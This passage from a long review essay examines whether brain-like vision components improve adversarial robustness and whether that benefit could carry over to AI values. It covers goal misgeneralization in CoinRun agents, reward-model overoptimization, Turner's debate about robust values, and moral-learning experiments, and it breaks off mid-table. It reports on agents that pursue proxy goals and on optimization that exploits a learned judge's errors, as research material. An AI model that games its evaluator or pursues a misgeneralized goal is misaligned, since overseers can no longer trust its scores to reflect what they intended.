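Their comparison covered 30 networks trained on ImageNet, three of them adversarially trained. They scored each network's similarity to the brain by how well its units predicted the responses of 102 monkey V1 neurons to 450 images of noise and natural-looking textures. They showed the network the same images, then applied partial least squares regression, which finds a few weighted sums of the network's units that vary closely with the neurons' responses and uses them to predict each neuron. They fitted the regression on nine tenths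 of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every image had been used for testing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the neurons' responses that these predictions capture.

They measured robustness as average accuracy under three very weak PGD attacks, the $L_\infty$ one limited to a quarter of a pixel level.

| Comparison | Networks | Correlation with V1 explained variance |
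|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 30 | 0.85 |
| Without the adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 30 | 0.94 |
| Attacks four times as large | 30 | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0.73 means that similarity to V1 accounts for about half of the variation in robustness among the 27 networks. General accuracy doesn't explain the correlation, since dividing robustness by clean accuracy strengthened it. But many of the networks are closely related, such as different sizes of ResNet, so they provide less evidence than 27 unrelated networks would. The larger attacks left little variation among the conventionally trained networks, so the correlation of 0.82 probably depends heavily on the three adversarially trained ones.

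The correlation could have several causes. V1-like features might make a network robust, robustness might make its features more V1-like, or a third factor, such as reliance on coarse image content, might produce both. Removing the noise from VOneNet took away most of its adversarial robustness but hardly changed how well it predicted V1, so VOneNet is weaker evidence for the first explanation than it seemed.

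A network can predict V1 perfectly and still be fragile. For example, suppose a V1 neuron's response equals $x_1$, the contrast of a coarse pattern. A network has one unit that responds with $x_1$ and another that responds with $50x_2$, where $x_2$ is the contrast of an unrelated, very fine pattern. The regression gives the second unit a weight of zero and explains all of the neuron's variation. But if the network classifies images by the sign of $x_1 + 50x_2$, an adversary can reverse its answer to an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ by lowering $x_2$ by just over 0.02. Explained variance reflects whether a network contains V1's features, and additional fragile features don't lower it.

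### How adversarial training changes a network's representations

The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than the other 27, although their training included no brain data. Robustness training can therefore increase brain similarity, and several studies have examined what this training changes.

One change is in how a population's activity varies across images. In mouse and monkey V1, the variance along the $n$th-largest independent direction of variation falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1, so the hundredth direction has about 1% of the variance of the first. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would have 10%. In theory, an exponent below 1 allows tiny image changes to cause very large changes in the response. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that two adversarially trained ResNets had higher exponents than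 their ordinary versions, though still well below 1. Slower decay means that more of the variation encodes fine detail, so this result also fits the idea that reliance on coarse content underlies both robustness and V1 similarity.

Adversarial training also changes how a network represents movement. If $r_t$ is the network's response to frame $t$ of a film, the curvature at that frame is the angle between successive changes:

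$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{(r_t - r_{t-1})\cdot(r_{t+1} - r_t)}{\|r_t - r_{t-1}\|\,\|r_{t+1} - r_t\|}\right).$$

When a dot crosses three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The changes between frames are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between them is 120 degrees. A unit that encodes the dot's position would respond with 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line with an angle of zero. If the path is straight, continuing the line predicts the next frame. Earlier experiments found that human perception and monkey V1 both straighten natural films. In V1, the angle was about 10 degrees smaller on average than in the pixels.

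Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-Like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that ordinary ResNet50s do not straighten their representations of natural movies beyond the earliest layers. ResNet50s trained on adversarial perturbations or Gaussian noise did so in later layers too, although their training used only still photographs. These networks also predicted V1 responses better than the ordinary ones did. In networks with a V1 front end, any straightening disappeared in the later layers. The noise-trained networks classified only 11% to 39% of clean images correctly, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet50, so these similarities to V1 do not require good object recognition.

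### Images that look the same only to a network

An adversarial perturbation makes a network respond differently to two images that people see as the same. Conversely, a model metamer is an image that produces the same activity in a network as a natural image but may look quite different to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by adjusting random noise until a network's activity at a chosen stage matched its activity for a photograph. They then asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

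People performed near chance at recognising metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks, and many of these metamers looked like noise. Training on images repainted in other styles, which raises shape bias, did not help. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so varying the training images is not enough.

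More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other had the VOneBlock. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often. A model's similarity to V1, IT or the stages between them, V2 and V4, also did not significantly predict how recognisable its metamers were.

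As described earlier, perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can steer people towards a chosen category. Gaziv and colleagues found that this also works from other starting images. People chose the intended category 55% of the time for pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% for images that began as random noise. More intensive adversarial training did not always make the attack on people stronger, as a network trained against perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 3 disrupted people's answers more than networks trained at limits of 1 or 10. Adversarial training thus makes a network more human-like in several ways, but the network's robustness does not reliably indicate how human-like it becomes.

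### A comparison of 118 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the relation on a larger scale with Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare models with brains and behaviour. They scored 118 of its models on 106 benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack at $L_\infty$ limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 pixel levels.

Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, compared with 72% in Dapello and colleagues' full set. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Average performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%.

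The correlations behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. Robustness correlated strongly and positively with how well models predicted V1 responses to natural-looking textures by partial least squares, which is essentially Dapello and colleagues' measure. The same was true for V2. Many behavioural benchmarks, however, correlated negatively with robustness to the two stronger attacks. The original finding therefore holds for the measure originally used, but not for brain similarity in general.

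Tests that use images with conflicting shape and texture also correlated strongly with robustness. Hoak and colleagues group these with the V1 and V2 benchmarks as tests of selectivity for texture or shape. But a model scores well on the conflict tests by choosing shape over texture, and on the neural benchmarks by predicting how neurons respond to textures, so the two groups may not measure the same property. The models also differed in architecture, which Gavrikov and Keuper had held fixed because it can itself produce correlations. And with 106 benchmarks to choose from, the strongest correlations are probably inflated.

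Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that gradient masking may have inflated the robustness reported for these networks. The failure is weak evidence of masking, given Dapello and colleagues' own checks for it. But the omission means the comparison provides no evidence about the best-known networks designed to resemble V1.

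### Where robust networks and people draw category boundaries

Robust networks could still categorize images differently from people. Adversarial training controls a network's outputs only in a small region around each training image, so Reznik and colleagues looked outside these regions for disagreements between people and the four adversarially trained networks described earlier.

For each pair of networks, they chose two categories, $A$ and $B$, from a list of eight that included lions, race cars and container ships. They then searched for an image $x$ that one network confidently labels $A$ and the other $B$, by minimizing

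$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, so the results contained object-like forms instead of noise. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Three images for each of 56 ordered category pairs and six network pairs made 1,008 images.

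Sixty people then chose between $A$ and $B$ without a time limit and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

| What predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on images built to expose it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, on images built to expose it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, on images built to expose it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16, on images built to expose it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
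| The four networks, on images built to expose the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |

People's uncertainty doesn't explain the low scores. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four targeted networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48% to 53% of their choices, while the majority choice of other people matched about 93%. On a measure that also compared how strong the preferences were, the two convolutional networks corresponded only weakly with people, and the two transformers showed no statistically significant correspondence.

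These scores are close to 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The two targeted networks always give different answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' scores must average 50% however people respond. One network could still have scored well above the others, but none did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 86% to 88%. No network came close to that with real people, so none of the four shares people's category boundaries.

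Networks that the search did not target give a better idea of the general gap between networks and people. The 17 additional networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often, though 17 networks are too few to detect a modest relation.

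Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust networks disagree, so the 14-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. They also didn't test any conventionally trained networks. They cite earlier work on digits and small photographs in which people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with a conventional one. So adversarial training may bring a network's boundaries closer to people's and still leave a large gap.

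### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that a much larger mismatch is what makes adversarial perturbations possible. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as all the images that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

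Misalignment here concerns images, not goals. A network is misaligned with people on "cat" if it confidently labels images as cats that people would not. To compare the two sets, Salvatore and colleagues estimate how many dimensions each has, mainly with the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the sampled images in direction $j$. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. They call the mismatch exponential because the number of possible images grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension allowed ten distinguishable values, 10 dimensions would allow $10^{10}$ images and 3,000 dimensions $10^{3000}$.

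Researchers sampled a network's manifold by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 0.9. For people, they used natural photographs of the class.

| Images | Total dimensions | Natural photographs | Conventional network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not compared here |

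CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, with over 135,000 dimensions for full-size images. Its manifold for a string of random letters was as large as those for real descriptions.

A network should be easy to fool if its class manifolds have many dimensions, because a manifold that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. The squared difference between two random brightness values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-sized images, with 3,072 values each, lie at a squared distance of about 512. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to a class manifold falls from about 500 to about 50 as the manifold grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Across 18 real networks, those with higher accuracy under AutoAttack tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images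 lay further from those manifolds. Nearly all the images sampled from the manifolds looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the fewest dimensions.

The sampling method for these images may account for some of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is already close to the maximum. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, which leaves the samples nearly as high-dimensional as the noise itself. A robust network requires a larger change, which gives the samples more structure. Dimension, distance and robustness may therefore all partly measure how much the noise must change before the network becomes confident. The 0.9 confidence threshold adds to this effect, since robust networks are typically only 60% to 70%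 confident even on photographs that they classify correctly.

The human side of the comparison is also incomplete, because ordinary photographs are only some of the images that people would call a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and speckled photographs. The measurements show that even the most robust networks classify many images with high confidence that look meaningless to people. They don't establish that high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability or that lowering it would remove the problem.

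### What brain-similarity scores can distinguish

The brain scores in these comparisons also have limits. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) scored 47 vision models against brain-imaging data from ten people who watched short videos. Models with very different designs and training were effectively tied for most brain regions. In nearly all regions, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. A linear prediction score therefore can't rank these models any further.

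Höfling and colleagues then looked at how each region's activity relates to activity in all the others. These relations were very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. For example, a model might predict V1 activity as well as another person's V1 does and still relate to later areas in the wrong way.

In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) compared trained networks with untrained copies that kept their random starting weights, using eight people's brain responses to 515 images. In some cases the two predicted the responses about equally well but captured different parts of them. Networks with equal scores can therefore differ in what they share with the brain.

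A good brain-similarity score shows that much of the recorded brain activity can be predicted from a network's units, but not that the network lacks fragile features, responds as variably as real neurons, or divides images into the same categories as people. Predicting the network's features from the brain recordings would help test for fragile features, because attacks are most likely to succeed through features that the recordings can't predict. Nakamura and colleagues cite work showing that even some model features that help predict brain activity can't be predicted from it. Researchers could test whether adversarial perturbations act mainly through such features, and whether removing those features makes a network more robust.

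## Whether the argument carries over from perception to values

All the evidence so far concerns perception. The hope that brain-like components would also improve an AI system's values depends on a further argument:

1. Brain-like components make perception robust.
2. Learned values fail in new situations for the same reasons that perception does.
3. Brain-like components would therefore make learned values robust too.

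Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two failures can share a cause even when a remedy works on only one of them. Training with noise, as in VOneNet, would help a system's values only if small disturbances caused them to go wrong.

### The best case for the argument

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues contains the best support for the argument, though they don't set it out in this form. People are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. These abilities all depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so a designer who reproduced the right parts might get several of them at once.

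The most promising link between perception and values is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Mineault and colleagues expect AI systems with human-like inductive biases to be cautious in new situations and to keep stable objectives when circumstances change. If several goals fit the training data, a system with human-like biases is more likely to learn the one its designer intended.

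Perception also supplies a reward in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own practice with that memory. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when the song sounds better than expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may compute some learned rewards, such as aesthetic preferences, in a similar way. If so, more reliable perception would also make these rewards more reliable.

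The roadmap separates robustness, which means responding safely to unexpected inputs, from specification, which means getting a system to do what its designers intend. It lists reverse-engineering the senses only under robustness. It proposes other projects for specification, such as inferring the brain's reward functions or training AI systems on a sequence of tasks modelled on evolution. It doesn't claim that a V1 front end would improve a system's values.

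Under one proposal summarised in the roadmap, vision may be the wrong part of the brain to copy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and makes up about 96% of the brain, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and supplies innate drives. In his view, all human goals ultimately come from the steering subsystem. V1 and IT belong to the neocortex, so copying them would leave out the source of human values.

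Mineault and colleagues also tested how well robustness transfers from one network to another, using an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained a second network to match its internal responses to clean examples of one-dimensional digits. With the smallest training set, this raised the second network's accuracy under attack from 45% to 62%, while adversarial training alone raised it to 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, increasing noise in the recorded responses reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. They conclude that neural data offer only a narrow direct path to robustness, but they hope that understanding the brain will inspire better methods.

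### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can test the premise that values and perception fail for the same reasons by studying systems whose goals are simple enough to observe. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

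The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. It had kept its skills but was pursuing a different goal. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

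Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to tell this failure from simple incompetence. They ask whether a path $\tau$ through the environment looks more like the work of an agent with some goal $R$ or of a "device" $d$, a policy that need not pursue any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a simple grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that got stuck when its own starting point moved had a probability of only 0.07.

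The failure does resemble a perceptual one, as Langosco and colleagues note, but more robust perception would not fix it. Suppose an agent has two perfect detectors, $c$ for the coin and $w$ for the end of the level, each equal to 1 where its object is present and 0 elsewhere. It estimates the reward at each place as

$$\hat r = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)w.$$

In training, the coin is always at the end, so $c = w$ and every value of $\alpha$ predicts the reward perfectly. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent expects a reward of $\alpha$ at the coin and $1-\alpha$ at the end. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent sees the coin clearly but runs past it.

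Including levels with a moved coin in the training data would fix the failure. On such a level, the estimate is too low by $1-\alpha$ at the coin and too high by the same amount at the end, so the squared errors sum to $2(1-\alpha)^2$. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes them, however rare such levels are. This fits the experiments. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

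The agent's internal evaluations also had less influence on its behaviour than one might expect. The agent consisted of a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals. Making a critic more robust might therefore leave behaviour unchanged, and Langosco and colleagues note that such a mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values.

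In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It recognized the keys correctly but had come to pursue them for their own sake.

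People show the same pattern. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care more about proxies such as food and love. According to Mineault and colleagues, some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on widely available, very tasty food combined with a reward for eating that never fully switches off. People recognise this food correctly, so their robust vision does not prevent the problem.

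### When a visual preference decides the goal

Perception sometimes influences which goal a system learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. People tend to classify objects by shape, so an agent with a more human-like visual bias might have chosen the line.

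Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. The reason seems to be how computers store colour. Yellow consists of full red and full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can barely detect a green line and goes for the gem, whereas one that relies on the green channel can detect both.

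Further tests partly supported this account. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The channel an agent relied on could depend on the random seed alone, which set its starting weights and training levels. In another test, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

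This is the most favourable case for extending the argument from perception to values, because the agent's visual features helped determine its goal. A front end that combined colours as the eye does might prevent this particular accident, but the VOneBlock might not, because each of its filters processes a single colour channel.

Training did not determine whether the maze agent should seek lines or yellow things, and neither choice is more robust. A human-like bias would help here only because the designer shares it. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving maze agents vision networks with high and low shape bias and training many copies of each.

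### A learned judge under pressure

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the training examples for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and evaluated them with the gold model.

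The gold score rose at first and then fell. The same thing happened whether they used reinforcement learning or simply generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before optimization. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. By $d = 7.4$ the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond that the answers are worse than before optimization.

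Picking the highest-scoring answer can be enough to expose a reward model's rare mistakes. Suppose a reward model is sound except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a flaw and gets the top score despite being worthless. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the best-scoring one, the chance of keeping a worthless answer is about 0.1%. With 1,000 answers it is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. The reward model's average accuracy stays high in all three cases, but its worst mistakes increasingly determine the result. Adversarial accuracy differs from corruption accuracy in the same way, because it depends on a network's worst-case errors rather than its average ones.

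Overoptimization resembles an adversarial attack much more than the CoinRun failure does. In overoptimization, a search process finds inputs that a learned evaluator misjudges, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursues the wrong goal. A more robust evaluator should delay the point at which further optimization makes true performance worse, so the argument carries over from perception to values best where values work like a classifier under optimization pressure.

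Even here the likeness is incomplete, because an adversarial perturbation stays within a small distance of a natural image, while a language model can rewrite its whole answer. Overoptimized answers may be more like the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues' networks confidently labelled as cats than like slightly altered photographs. The robustness from V1 front ends had almost disappeared at a perturbation size of 4/255, so there is little reason to expect similar components to withstand a far less restricted search. A front end for images also has no obvious counterpart in a model that judges text.

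Newer work suggests that the problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. Answers again improved and then got worse, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for true quality. The formula above fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, much as image classifiers rely on texture. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

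More human data might help, but it isn't yet possible to predict by how much from Gao and colleagues' results. They varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A fair test of brain-like components would need to hold this amount fixed. Researchers could train one judge with an added brain-like objective, one with adversarial training and one with neither, and match their accuracy on ordinary answers. They could then compare how far a model can be optimized against each judge before the true quality of its answers falls.

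### Right answers, power and human mistakes

A picture of a chihuahua still shows a chihuahua after a small change. Researchers limit the size of an attack so that the right answer stays the same, which lets them count any change in the network's answer as an error. But a new moral situation may have no agreed answer, and Mineault and colleagues list moral judgement among the tasks for which explicit labels are hard to obtain.

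Small changes can also matter morally. "She borrowed the car with his permission" and "She borrowed the car without his permission" differ by three letters, but a good judge should treat them differently. Training a system to ignore every small change would make its moral judgement worse. The system would need to ignore only the morally irrelevant changes, and identifying those already requires good values.

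Tests of values must also vary more than the input. An image classifier can have the same task in every test, naming a category. An agent in a new situation may have new incentives, more power or less supervision, and its values may fail because actions that were impossible or unrewarding in training have become attractive. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Better perception that improved an agent's skills but not its goal could turn a harmless failure into a harmful one.

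People often find it reassuring when a system shares their perceptual mistakes, because they can anticipate them, but shared moral mistakes are less welcome. Mineault and colleagues note that people favour their own family, political group or race, and that others can manipulate them by exploiting their mental shortcuts. A system could score high on error consistency with human judges by sharing their favouritism. Mineault and colleagues also note that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones.

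A closer match to human representations does not guarantee better behaviour either. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that models which recognise objects better often agree less with human judgements. It also describes a U-shaped result, in which models whose representations were very close to people's or very far from them could learn new tasks from fewer examples than models in between. A component that makes a system only partly human-like may therefore bring no benefit. The roadmap itself cites a null result from fine-tuning language models on brain scans recorded during moral decisions.

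### Whether values need to be robust at all

The overoptimization case matters only if AI systems need a judge that can withstand optimization. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that they don't, and that a grading scheme robust enough for an AI to optimize against is unnatural and extremely hard to build.

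His argument depends on the difference between caring about something and caring about someone's evaluation of it. An agent that cares only about how many diamonds an expert thinks its plan will produce has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. An agent that cares about diamonds has no such reason, because fooling the expert produces no diamonds. Similarly, a doctor who wants her patients to recover has no motive to falsify their test results.

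On this view, values influence decisions. They guide an agent's search for plans, but the agent doesn't search for the plans that activate them most strongly. They can therefore be imperfect without causing disaster, just as two people can both care about their studies while one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also try to avoid situations that would mislead its values, because being misled would get it less of what it wants. Its values would then not need the worst-case robustness that adversarial tests measure.

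Critics reply that this only moves the problem into the AI's own values. Suppose a developer wants an AI to value diamonds, but the AI's concept of a diamond is slightly off and includes some cheap imitation. The AI may fill warehouses with imitations without ever trying to fool anyone. The developer would see this as exploiting an error, but the AI would see it as an excellent plan. Reflection doesn't help, because the AI uses its own values to decide what counts as being misled. The CoinRun agent is a simple example, since it learned the wrong goal without trying to trick a judge.

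Even when no one is looking for errors, an agent that compares many plans and picks the one it rates highest also tends to favour plans that it overrates. The more plans it compares, the larger the error is likely to be. Turner accepts this but thinks the damage can stay small if the agent considers mostly ordinary plans. How robust its values must be then depends on how widely it searches and how much its concepts differ from people's.

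If Turner is right that a well-designed agent wouldn't put its own values under that kind of pressure, the closest parallel between robust perception and robust values matters much less. If his critics are right, errors in a system's values matter more as it searches more widely. A brain-like component would then have to protect against a very wide search, but those tested on images have mostly protected against very small changes.

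## Experiments on moral judgement and sycophancy

A few experiments measure something closer to values than object recognition is, such as whether a system can learn people's moral ratings, or whether it keeps describing a picture correctly when a user insists on something false. Some change how much a model resembles people or brains, while others only compare existing models. Most of the positive evidence concerns resemblance to people's judgements rather than to recorded brain activity.

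### Learning what people consider wrong

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) trained simulated agents to learn human ratings of 50 short action descriptions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Twenty people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100. Other groups rated the actions on nine other qualities, including honesty and fairness but also popularity and difficulty. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were to one another.

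At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating, plus a little noise, as a reward. Choices rated below 50 counted as bad. The agent learned from 25 of the 50 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

The agent could not change how it represented the actions. It had a fixed table of similarities, from which it predicted the ratings of new actions. In the simplest version of the method, the prediction is

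$$\hat y = K_*^{T}K^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among known actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between known and new ones. Suppose the agent has learned that theft scores 40 points below the midpoint of 50 and buying a coffee scores 20 above it, and its table treats the two as unrelated. If refusing to pay a taxi driver has a similarity of 0.8 to theft and 0.1 to buying coffee, the agent predicts 0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × 20 = −30, or a rating of 20. With the two similarities swapped, it predicts a rating of 62 and may well refuse to pay.

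Wynn and colleagues varied the similarity table in three ways. They first invented moral scores, built a perfect table from them, and corrupted it by replacing some or all of the 50 scores with random ones. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with less accurate tables learned more slowly and made more bad choices. With enough corruption, they did worse than an agent that ignored similarity. This is a true intervention, but the perfect table was built from the same scores the agent had to learn, so corrupting it was bound to hurt performance.

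Wynn and colleagues then took tables from 20 language models. The correlation between these tables and people's similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. On new actions, agents with more human-like tables earned higher moral ratings (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). During learning, these agents also earned higher ratings (0.36) but made slightly more bad choices (0.14). They explain that the extra bad choices had ratings just below 50, while severely bad ones became rarer.

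These correlations don't isolate the effect of human-like similarity, because a model that understands language better may do better on both measures. The reported p-values are also too low. Some correlations as weak as 0.13 have p-values below 0.0001, which is impossible with 20 independent models, so the tests must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence.

The third method avoids the problem of comparing different models. Wynn and colleagues moved each model's table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. The human similarities therefore contain useful information, but some of it may be moral. People may judge theft and refusing to pay as similar because both are wrong. If so, the agent received some of the answers through its table. Asking people to compare only the settings or physical movements involved would help test this.

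As a control, Wynn and colleagues built a table from each description's length in characters and had agents learn those lengths instead of moral ratings. The results table gives the number of bad choices in 1,000 steps.

| Similarity table | What the agent had to learn | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
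| Human | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

Human similarities helped with morality much more than with the length of a description, so they don't simply make every task easier. But length is almost unrelated to the action described, so it is a weak control. A stronger one would use a representation that captures the meaning of the actions well but organises them differently from how people do.

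People supplied only the ratings, and Wynn and colleagues simulated all the learning. The agents received ratings averaged over 20 people instead of one person's inconsistent reactions. The new actions came from the same pool as the old ones, so the test did not involve a new kind of situation. Human ratings were the only reward, so agents gained nothing by acting against them.

In a further test, nine chat models played a text version of the game. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement, and the correlation between human-like similarity and immoral choices was only −0.16. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) applies a related idea to robots, using people's preferences to align a robot's visual representations with its user's. Both studies concern similarity to people rather than to brains.

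### Training on scans of moral judgement

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models more brain-like, using a method similar to neural regularization in vision. Their data came from an earlier study with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. People in the scanner read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and judged each on a four-point scale.

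Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four models from the BERT family, with 108 million to 864 million parameters. They added one output stage that predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions and another that answered questions from the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. They trained some models on the questions alone and others on both the questions and brain scans, either together or in sequence.

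The brain score in the next table is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on scans not used to make the prediction. Accuracy is the average on the ETHICS test questions.

| Model | Brain score before fine-tuning | Brain score after questions and scans | Accuracy, questions only | Accuracy, questions and scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
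| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
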